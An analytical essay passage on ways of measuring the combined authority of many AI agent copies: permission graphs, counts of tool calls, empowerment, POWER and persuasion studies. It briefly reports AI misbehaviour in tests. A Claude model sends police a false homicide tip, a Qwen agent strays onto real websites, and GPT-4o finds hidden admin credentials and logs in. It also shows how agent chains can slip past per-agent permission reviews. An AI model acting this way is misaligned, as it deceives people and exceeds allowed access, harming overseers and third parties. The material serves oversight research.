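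As an example, suppose the payments company has a service division and a finance division, and runs three agents.

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Customer emails (service) | Case notes (service) |
| Refunds | Case notes (service), customer balances (finance) | Payment requests (finance) |
| Treasury | Payment requests (finance), cash ledger (finance) | Wire transfers (finance) |

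Let s be 1.75 for all of these resources. The complaints agent and the refunds agent meet at the case notes. The largest span between them runs from the case notes to the customer balances, which are in different divisions, so it is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The refunds agent and the treasury agent meet at the payment requests. Their largest span runs from the payment requests to the cash ledger, both in finance, so it is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The complaints agent and the treasury agent have no point of contact.

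With a threshold of 0.2, the graph has two arrows:

complaints → refunds → treasury.

Parisel defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as everything it can do itself, plus everything that agents further along the arrows can do. The effective autonomy of the complaints agent therefore includes wire transfers, and anyone who can email the company might be able to start a chain that ends in one. A review of the agent's own permissions would show only that it can read emails and write case notes, which seem harmless.

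The graph also helps find approvals that may not be real checks. Parisel flags a pair of agents if one can approve the other's access and a chain of influence connects them in either direction. In the example, if a payment request from the refunds agent releases a wire, the graph flags the refunds and treasury agents. Parisel separately caps the span of what any one agent can do, directly or through others, and requires somebody to authorize every arrow.

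The choice of threshold is a serious weakness, though. If the company raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, the arrow from refunds to treasury disappears, wire transfers drop out of the complaints agent's effective autonomy, and the flag disappears, even though nobody has changed any permissions. The two finance agents fall below the new threshold because they work in the same division, but a fraudulent wire would be just as hard to recover.

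Parisel acknowledges several other gaps. Span doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource, so the distance between reading a ledger and deleting it is zero. The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity, but not financial loss or physical safety. The graph doesn't represent time or conditional approvals, so it may show a chain that could never run in practice. The graph is meant for screening systems during design, and an arrow is a reason to look more closely. The evidence so far consists of definitions, proofs and an invented company, and Parisel leaves testing the thresholds and the accuracy of the warnings to future work.

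For measuring a model's total authority, the graph is most useful where agents running that model connect to agents running other models. If all three agents in the example run the same model, its total authority already includes wire transfers, and no arrows are needed to show it. If the treasury agent runs a different developer's model, the first model's permissions don't include wire transfers, but the graph shows that it might still cause one through the treasury agent. The company can list such outcomes separately from those the model can bring about directly.

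### Weights, missed routes and people

AuthorityLens gives all 599 outcomes equal weight, so clearing a terminal screen counts as much as replacing a password. Chen and colleagues describe this as a convention for comparing products and say that users can assign other weights. Other weights can produce a very different result. One of the two outcomes that Codex can't reach in Ask mode is a password change under particular conditions. If that outcome had half the weight and the remaining 598 shared the other half equally, reach in Ask mode would fall from 0.997 to 0.499, and switching to Full Access would double it. Equal weights are hard to defend for irreversible outcomes, because a hundred minor powers could outweigh one that could ruin the company.

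Missed routes can make a system look less powerful, or better checked, than it is. Because the researchers may have overlooked ways to bring about an outcome, their figure for reach is a minimum, and the number of participants they report for each outcome within reach is a maximum. The average participation could be too high or too low, because a missed route might bring a new outcome within reach that needs several participants. The individual scores could also be too high or too low, because a missed route might raise an assistant's score and make a reviewer unnecessary. The results apply only to the August 2026 versions that the researchers inspected. Developers of coding agents release updates often, and an update could open a new route without changing any setting that a customer can see.

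The measure does not account for likelihood. An outcome counts as within reach whether the assistant would attempt it every day or never, which suits a measure of ability. But a reviewer also counts as necessary whether they read each request or approve everything. Chen and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that people accept most permission prompts. If the person in Ask mode approved every request without reading it, the assistant could in practice bring about 597 outcomes instead of 318, and its score of 0.764 would be far too reassuring. A company could check for this by mixing in requests that reviewers should refuse and counting how many they approve.

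No single party is likely to see the permissions of every copy, so a total for the whole model would require thousands of firms to measure their systems against the same list and report the results. The 599 outcomes wouldn't be enough, because they are meant for coding agents and include nothing as specific as freezing an account at a small bank.

People outside the system are even harder to include. A clerk who has to approve a wire transfer can be listed in the table as a participant, and a copy that needs the clerk's approval gets half the credit for the outcome. But 100,000 savers who follow a copy's advice into the same bad fund are not in the table, because they move the money with their own permissions. The copy may need no permission beyond the right to answer questions.

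## Measuring by counts of actions

A computer can log every message in which a copy advises savers to buy a bad fund, whereas a table of permissions has no entry for that advice, even if 100,000 savers follow it. Firms already keep many such logs, and counts from different copies can be added together. One objection is that counts leave out powers that nobody has used, which is the exercise fallacy described earlier. Counts also record copies' actions unevenly, because the total depends on what is logged as one action.

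### Tokens, calls, transactions and messages

Suppose one of the payments company's copies handles a dispute over a $60 charge. It uses 20,000 tokens to read and think about the complaint. It makes six tool calls (requests to outside programs), for example to look up the customer or check the merchant's records. One call refunds the $60 and another emails the customer. The case therefore counts as 20,000 tokens, six tool calls, one transaction or one message, depending on the unit.

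The company's 20,000 copies close a million cases a day. If 8 percent of cases end in a refund, a day's work looks roughly like this.

| Unit | Count per day | Who has a log |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 billion | Whoever runs the model |
| Tool calls | 6 million | Whoever runs the model, the company, and the operators of the tools |
| Transactions | 80,000 | The company, its bank and its payment processor |
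| Messages | 1 million | The company and its email provider |

Tokens are the easiest of these to count and the furthest from outcomes, since a copy can use many of them reading and thinking without changing anything. Transactions are much closer to outcomes, but they leave out everything that isn't a payment. Tool calls cover nearly every way a copy can act on the outside world, so most of the research uses them.

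Nobody has all of these logs, and even a bank that counts payments from many firms may not know whether a person or a copy of the AI system started each payment.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the company's own logs of the service that lets customers connect their software to its Claude models. Claude rated each call for risk from 1 to 10, where 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. It also rated autonomy, meaning how far the agent was working without explicit human instructions.

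About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

These figures are reassuring about ordinary use but less informative about total authority, mainly because Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. A measure of what copies can do together needs those links. Claude could read the instructions and conversation that came with each call, but the analysis couldn't reconstruct what a series of calls added up to. If one copy at the payments company requested a $1 million wire and another approved it, the request might look like routine paperwork and the approval like a routine check, and nothing in the sample would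 connect them.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, although some customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Estimated involvement fell from 87 percent for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 percent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

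A person can be involved in a decision without really making it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts chose it 86 percent of the time. They weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But a log would record a human in the loop every time, even if the agent had largely made the decision.

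The sample has other limitations. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. Longer tasks contribute more calls, which helps explain why software engineering made up nearly half the sample. The data covers only one developer and ends in early 2026.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts whole sessions, which avoids the problem of isolated calls, but it covers only one product. It also estimates the work's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and finds that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 percent in seven months. This doesn't update the 0.8 percent figure, because the value of a task doesn't determine how easily it can be undone.

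### What 0.8 percent leaves open

In the sample, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls. At the same rate, a billion calls would include 8 million irreversible ones. That number is less alarming given Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but usually doesn't need to be.

The share of calls that are irreversible can be the same on a day of harmless emails as on a day with a disastrous loss. Suppose the payments company's copies make a million calls on Monday, of which 8,000 are customer emails, which can't be unsent, and the rest are reversible. On Tuesday they also make a million calls, but the irreversible ones are 7,999 customer emails and one $1 million wire to a thief. The irreversible share is 0.8 percent on both days.

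The three percentages also don't show how the risks overlap. If 27 percent of the irreversible calls had no person involved, as in the sample overall, that would be about 2,200 calls. But the actual number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000, and a firm deciding where to add a human approval step would want to know it.

Very rare events create another problem. Suppose one call in 10 million causes a catastrophe. The chance that a random sample of 998,481 calls contains none of them is

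(1 − 1/10,000,000)^998,481 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So the sample would probably contain no catastrophes, while a billion calls would contain about 100. Even if someone checked every call in the sample and found none, the true rate could be as high as about three per million, or 3,000 in a billion calls, at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic also left out of its published results any group of similar calls that came from too few customers. This protects privacy, but it could hide a single firm that lets its copies do something unusually dangerous.

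### Weighting by severity

The natural response is to count serious actions more heavily. If n₁ is the number of actions of one kind and w₁ is the harm that each can do, then

severity-weighted count = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

with one term for each kind of action. Suppose an unwanted email does $5 of harm and the wire does $1 million. Monday's total is then 8,000 × $5 = $40,000, and Tuesday's is about $1.04 million, or 26 times as much. The irreversible share didn't change at all.

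This works only if the weights can be far enough apart. On a scale from 1 to 10, the emails might score 2 each and the wire 10. Monday's total would then be 16,000 and Tuesday's 16,008, a rise of 0.05 percent. Anthropic doesn't add up its risk scores this way, and it describes them as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements. The scores are useful for ranking actions, but a ranking doesn't show how many emails are as bad as one stolen million.

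The weights also need to reflect what an action did, because one tool name can cover very different outcomes. Submitting a web form could mean joining a mailing list, but Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that a Claude model used one during a test to send police a false tip about a homicide. An average over similar actions can hide the same variety. In Anthropic's sample, automated cryptocurrency trades had an average risk of 2.2, only half a point above automated meeting reminders. That average may be fair if most of the trades were small or simulated, but it would barely change if one of them emptied a company's account.

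A harder problem is that a refund or an account freeze can do far more harm when thousands of others happen on the same day. A fixed weight for each action cannot reflect this, so the weights have to apply to combinations of actions across copies. This requires the linked records that Anthropic lacks for its customers' software.

Some harms have no credible dollar price, and a firm could count these separately instead of including them in the total. The hospital, for instance, might report 40,000 routine messages, 12 disclosures of patient records and no deletions of drug records. Three numbers are harder to compare than one, but a reader can see at once which matters most.

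### Counting tools instead of calls

A researcher without access to private logs can count the tools that developers publish for agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers, and Stein found 19,388 servers from November 2024 to February 2026.

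A language model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model's choice 81 percent of the time.

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over 16 months, according to the paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting figure as 24 percent. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, and many of the new ones were built for cryptocurrency transfers that may be irreversible. Stein counts 1,578 such servers by February.

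The share of action tools understates the change, because total downloads also grew from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Even if the share had stayed the same, downloads of action tools would have increased about 175-fold.

These figures measure how available tools are rather than how much they are used. A download records that somebody installed a server, perhaps only to try it out. One company might install a payment server once and send 10,000 payments through it, while another installs it on 10,000 temporary machines and sends none. Stein has download data for only 3,854 of the servers. He also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Each installation of a server with 19 tools for reading accounts and one for wiring money would therefore add 19 perception uses and one action use, even if its owner used it only for wires.

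A tool's purpose is also harder to infer when the tool is more general. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a fairly clear purpose, but one that controls a web browser could be used to book a restaurant or empty a bank account. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of those downloads were of servers whose tools can take actions. Stein acknowledges that his method can count such tools but can't usefully classify what agents do with them.

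Stein also tried to measure the stakes, using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employers. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, though finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. But an occupation's score is a poor way to weight a particular tool by severity. Medicine is a high-stakes occupation, yet he found that medical tools typically help with less critical tasks, such as processing images rather than authorizing prescriptions. He suggests that later work could classify actions by duration, reversibility and consequences, and that the right categories may differ between industries.

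### One script or a thousand calls

Software engineers can greatly change the number of tool calls without changing the outcome. Anthropic recommends one way to do this in its advice on using MCP. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database. Usually, the agent calls one tool to fetch the transcript, reads it, and then writes out the full text again in a second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could take an extra 50,000 tokens.

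Anthropic suggests that the agent instead write a short program that fetches the transcript and puts it straight into the database, so the text never passes through the model. The agent can also load descriptions of only the tools it needs. In Anthropic's example, these changes reduce the task from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. A regulator that measured authority in tokens would record a fall of 98.7 percent, even though the database ends up with the same transcript.

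Programs can also repeat an action. If a copy at the payments company has 1,000 refunds to make, it can call the refund tool 1,000 times or make one call to run a program that loops through the list. The developer would log 1,000 calls in the first case and one in the second, but the refund tool would log 1,000 refunds in both. This is a good reason to count actions where they take effect, at the bank or database, even though it means collecting logs from many more organizations.

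The developer's log may also contain less information about what the program did. Anthropic presents this partly as a privacy benefit, because customers' names and addresses can move between systems without passing through the model. But anyone reviewing the refunds would need records from the computer that ran the program.

The number of calls can also vary widely for the same harmless task. An agent might read a 10,000-row spreadsheet in one call or request each row separately. If an update switched a company's copies of the agent from one method to the other, the number of calls could rise or fall sharply, and an analyst might mistake a change in programming style for a change in authority. A limit on calls would also push firms toward longer programs, which are harder for a person to check than single requests.

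### One update and 8.5 million machines

A single action can have an enormous effect. In a clear example that didn't involve an AI agent, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update in July 2024 to its security software, which ran on computers in banks, hospitals and airlines around the world. The update crashed Windows machines, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices.

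CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. The file contained settings that determined which suspicious behavior the software looked for. CrowdStrike had tested the template for these settings in March and released four sets based on it by late April, all without trouble. On July 19 it released two more. One contained faulty data but passed the checking program because of a bug in that program. When computers loaded the file, the security software tried to read memory outside the proper area, and Windows crashed.

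CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, it had affected an average of about 109,000 machines per minute. Counting releases would not have revealed anything unusual, since there were three from this template in April and two on July 19, making July's count slightly lower.

Counting the affected machines would have been much better, but still not enough, because a crashed laptop at home and a crashed computer at an airport each add one to the total. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows machines were affected, and attributed the broad economic and social effects to the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run critical services. Delta Air Lines alone canceled more than 7,000 flights.

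Withdrawing the update also didn't repair machines that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days after the release, about 99 percent of the affected software's usual Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Most of the damage to the computers was therefore reversible within two weeks, but not soon enough for a hospital that needed its records on the morning of the release.

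AI agents already deploy fixes to live web applications, and one group of such calls in Anthropic's sample had an average risk of 3.6. Each deployment could be a single call, whether the fix goes to a website with ten visitors a day or to software that thousands of firms depend on. To distinguish these cases, a log would have to record how many people or machines each action can reach before somebody checks the result.

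CrowdStrike's planned remedy reduces that number by releasing such updates to gradually larger groups of machines, starting with a small trial group. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and staff had stopped there, the fault would have affected 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Splitting one release into several would have increased the count of actions but greatly reduced how many machines each one could affect.

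### What counts do well

Counts work best when harm builds up through many similar actions, as when Knight Capital's runaway trading program turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades. A sudden rise in refunds, deleted files or failed logins can show that something has changed, even if nobody yet knows why.

Adding the counts from all copies makes such changes much easier to detect. Suppose each of the payments company's 20,000 copies makes an average of four refunds a day. If refunds occur independently, one copy's daily count has a standard deviation of √4 = 2. A flaw that made every copy issue 10 percent more refunds would raise each copy's daily average by only 0.4, a fifth of a standard deviation, so a manager watching one copy would be unlikely to notice.

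For all the copies together, the average is 80,000 refunds a day and the standard deviation is √80,000, or about 283. The same flaw adds 8,000 refunds, which is 28 standard deviations. The flaw's effect grows in proportion to the number of copies, N, while the random variation grows only with √N.

Real refunds aren't independent, because one bad product can bring in thousands of complaints on the same day. Daily counts will therefore vary more than this formula gives, so the company should compare each day with the variation in its own past records. Even so, a company should expect a flaw in the weights to cause a small change in every copy, and a combined count is one of the few ways to find that change early.

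An alarm based on the number of actions might stop a slow loss through refunds after a few million dollars, but it would not stop a single wire transfer, because the count would go from zero to one only when the money left.

Counts of published tools can give much earlier but vaguer warning. Stein notes that an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added its own version to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. A financial regulator that saw payment tools multiplying could start asking banks about them before most customers had used one.

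Counts can also help companies decide which permissions to take away. If 20,000 copies have had a login for wire transfers for a year and none has ever sent a transfer, the company can probably remove the login without disrupting anyone's work.

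## Measuring by downstream influence

*Counterfactual influence* is how much an outcome would differ if the holder were absent or acted otherwise. Suppose copies of an AI system recommend a fund to 100,000 savers. If 30 percent buy it after talking to a copy, and 2 percent would have bought it on their own, the copies' influence is 28 percentage points. A log of the recommendations isn't enough to calculate this, because it doesn't record how many savers would have bought the fund anyway.

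Influence comes closer than the other candidates to what people want a cap to limit, because it includes effects however they come about. The savers' purchases count even though the copies spent nothing, and a software release counts for every machine it crashes. But influence is hard to calculate, and the first problem is deciding whose absence to imagine.

### Removing one copy or all of them

For a given outcome, let v(G) be 1 if the group G can bring it about and 0 if it can't. Then

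influence of one copy = v(all copies) − v(all copies except that one).

Suppose the payments company runs two copies, A and B, and either can delete the archive of closed disputes. If A disappears, B can still delete the archive, so A's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. B's influence is also 0. But if both disappear, nobody can delete it, so the pair's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. An auditor who checked the copies one at a time would conclude that neither has any influence.

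If copy A has to request a wire transfer and copy B has to approve it, the metric overcounts instead. Removing either copy stops the transfer, so each scores 1 and the total is 2 for one outcome.

| Arrangement | A | B | Sum | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With more copies, the sum can move in the opposite direction to authority. It takes 101 copies to refund more than $1 million in a day, so if the company runs exactly 101, each one is necessary and the scores add up to 101. If the company adds one more copy, no single copy is necessary any longer, and the sum drops to zero. With 20,000 copies, the auditor would have to remove 19,900 of them to put the outcome out of reach. (Voting blocs work in a similar way, since a thousand coordinated votes can usually settle a result that one vote almost never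 does.)

So influence has to be calculated for the whole group at once. The result also depends on what would replace the group. If the payments company switched off its copies, its staff would pay many of the same refunds, so the copies' influence on an ordinary day may be small. That would understate their authority, because they could pay out $200 million if somebody instructed them to. A measure of ability has to compare what ordinarily happens with the most different outcome the group could bring about.

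### What a Shapley division repairs

With the Shapley value, individual scores add up to the total credit for an outcome. If the participants arrive one at a time, the one whose arrival makes the outcome possible gets the credit. Each participant's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

If either copy can delete the archive, the first to arrive gets the credit, and if the wire needs both copies, the second gets it. Each copy arrives first half the time, so each scores 1/2 in both cases and the total is always 1. This is useful for dividing a cost, such as an insurance premium that several departments share.

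This score is much less useful for limiting authority. A copy that can delete the archive by itself gets the same 1/2 as a copy that needs a partner to send a wire. Each copy's score also falls as the number of copies grows, so a firm could meet a limit on individual scores by running more copies.

The division also depends on how many participants share a job. Suppose a wire transfer needs two copies of the model and a human clerk. Each scores 1/3, so the copies together have 2/3. If the company counts the copies as one holder, the model's share falls to 1/2. If it splits the copies' part of the job among nine copies, all necessary, their combined share rises to 9/10, even though the clerk can still stop every transfer.

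### Empowerment

The scores so far all require a named outcome. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of control that doesn't. It was meant to be a single quantity that could describe a bacterium's closeness to sugar, a chimpanzee's social rank and a person's bank balance, all of which give the organism more options.

Counting the available actions seems like the obvious approach, and it helps in the board game Othello, where players with more possible moves tend to do better. But two actions can have the same result, and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated an agent's actions as messages that pass through the environment and arrive at its sensors. *Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that could get through:

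empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S),

where A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If n states are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

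Suppose an agent has four actions, and each leads to a different state. The agent transmits the most information by picking each action a quarter of the time, which makes H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2. The action determines the state, so H(S | A) = 0, and empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same state, only three states are possible and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent's action doesn't change the probability of any state, empowerment is zero. A two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position 10 percent of the time gives about 0.53 bits of empowerment.

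*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the general rule that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Its first example is a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay still. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but on an open grid these lead to only 61 squares, so empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, rather than the 11.6 bits that counting sequences would give.

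Empowerment has two properties that a measure of authority needs. It takes the maximum over all the ways the agent could act, so it includes powers the agent has not yet used. It also measures causal influence rather than correlation, since Salge and colleagues define it by what happens when someone sets the action deliberately.

A third property is less suitable. The original definition counts only effects that the agent itself perceives. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who makes a particular neuron fire without noticing. A neurosurgeon can see the effect, but it doesn't count for the person. This restriction makes sense for an animal deciding where to go, but a copy of an AI system that deletes a hospital's records has the same authority whether or not it sees the result.

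Empowerment doesn't add up across copies either. If either of two copies can flip the same switch, each has 1 bit of empowerment while the other does nothing, but the pair also has only 1 bit. If the switch moves only when both copies press it, each has 0 bits while the other does nothing, but the pair has 1 bit.

### Estimates for language models

Nobody can list every state that a language model can reach on the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates a version of empowerment from records of agents at work. Its method, EELMA, first turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same numbers. It then trains two scoring functions to distinguish the state that actually came later from random alternatives. One uses only the current situation, and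 the other also uses the agent's action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much information the action carries about the later state.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they stopped agents from reasoning step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the maze and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

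The next test compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks. In three of the four areas, agents with higher empowerment tended to perform better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But four models are very few for a correlation, and pooling the WebArena results gave only 0.39. The fourth area, shopping, showed no relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

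Two of the failures show how useless actions can raise empowerment. In 40 percent of its runs, the Qwen model left the imitation websites for real ones such as Reddit, which raised its empowerment because it reached many new states, though none were relevant to its task. On a customer-service test for a retailer, where models passed only 3 to 7 percent of tasks, the smallest model had the highest empowerment because it invented invalid commands that produced a wide variety of error messages.

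The result most relevant to authority came from a website that hid the administrator's login details on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error. EELMA had no instruction to look for logins, which suggests that a monitor could flag some gains in access without a list of every kind in advance.

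However, EELMA measures what Song and colleagues call effective empowerment, which depends on the actions the agent tends to take, whereas the original definition of empowerment uses the best possible choice of actions. EELMA therefore leaves out powers the agent never uses, which is the exercise fallacy again. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it wouldn't count the savers' purchases either.

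### Averaging over goals

POWER is a measure that asks how well an agent could do at many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe a goal as a list of rewards, one for being in each state. For a starting state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best total reward the agent could collect from s onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of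 two random numbers. The result depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end gets the highest possible score. They respond by proving that certain comparisons hold for most sets of goals, but someone who wants a number for one system still has to choose a set.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) avoids this choice by not using a single number. It defines one position as at least as powerful as another if its holder can bring about every future that the other's holder can. This definition works for any goal, but it leaves many pairs of positions unranked. For example, it can't rank a rich person who can't leave the house against a poor person who can travel, because each has options that the other lacks.

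### One switch and a page of text

Suppose one copy controls a switch with two settings, "normal" and "delete every patient record". It can reach two states, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another copy writes 500 words into a file that nobody reads, choosing each word freely from 50,000. It can produce 50,000⁵⁰⁰ different texts, so its empowerment is 500 × log₂ 50,000, or about 7,800 bits. By this measure, the second copy has about 7,800 times as much control as the one that can delete every patient record.

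POWER has the same weakness. Suppose a copy can put a system into any of 1,000 harmless states and keep it there. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 1,000/1,001. If the company adds a catastrophic state to the choices, POWER becomes 1,001/1,002, a rise of about one millionth. Goals that gave the catastrophic state more weight would produce a bigger rise, but someone would first have to identify that state.

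*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of the problem for people who work with an AI assistant. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can choose controls that give the person unlimited influence over irrelevant details, even when other controls would let the person reach every goal they might have.

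They also prove a result in the other direction. If a person can reliably achieve whichever of N separate goals the person chooses, an observer can tell from the results which goal it was. Identifying one of N goals takes log₂ N bits, so the person's empowerment must be at least log₂ N. Someone who can reliably achieve any of four goals therefore has at least 2 bits. But 2 bits don't guarantee that someone can achieve four goals, or even one. If the controls were rewired so that each button produced the result meant for another, the same amount of information would get through, but every attempt would fail.

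A cap on empowerment would therefore limit how many outcomes a group could reliably choose between, but it would be useless against the switch. Choosing reliably between "normal" and "delete" takes only 1 bit, so a cap that prevented it would also prevent the copies from reliably answering a yes-or-no question.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of empowerment as a goal for AI assistants, objecting that the measure has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine an alternative that starts with a declared set of goals and estimates the probability that a person would attain each one if they tried. Someone could apply this to an AI model by replacing the goals with the outcome list. If a clerk approves 90 percent of fraudulent wires without reading them, the wire would score 0.9 instead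 of a simple yes or no. But the published formula treats all goals alike, whatever their labels, so deleting the patient records would count the same as any other outcome unless someone gave it extra weight.

### Influence through people

Researchers can already measure influence well in one area, persuasion, because they can randomly assign who talks to an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the comparison group, a chatbot discussing something unrelated to politics. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

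The figures below are in points on that scale. The middle column compares the human persuaders with the unrelated chat, and the last column shows how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
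| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated chat, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional fundraisers achieved.

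The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies similarly short and slow, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A permission list would include the same entry, "send messages", for both the restricted and unrestricted AI.

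The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The fading matters less for a decision that people make soon after the conversation and can't take back, such as a vote.

These results don't translate directly into influence on society. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and outside an experiment many people would close the chat long before 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also stress that the overall effect depends on what the AI replaces. The gain is 14.7 pence per person if it replaces a fundraiser and 21.3 pence if it replaces nobody.

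Scale matters at least as much as persuasiveness. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The payments company's copies hold a million a day, which is as many as 100 of those canvassers had held in their whole careers.

A model's influence can also be missed when rivals use the same model. Suppose two campaigns use copies of it to argue for opposite sides. Their efforts might cancel out, and an analyst who removed every copy could find the same result. But the developer could help one side by changing which positions the model will argue for, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise. A measure of total authority would have to estimate what would happen if all the copies argued for one side.

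### Reliance that grows

The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of single conversations, but people who find an assistant useful may come to follow its advice more often. Oberman models this for an AI that can only give advice. With probability ε, a person does what the AI recommends, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The AI's influence on one decision is then

influence = ε × (difference between the advised behavior and the usual behavior).

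If savers follow advice 30 percent of the time, and only 2 percent would buy the bad fund on their own, advice to buy it raises the share who do by 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294, or 29.4 percentage points. Among 100,000 savers with $20,000 each, that comes to an extra $588 million in the fund.

The model lets ε change from one exchange to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

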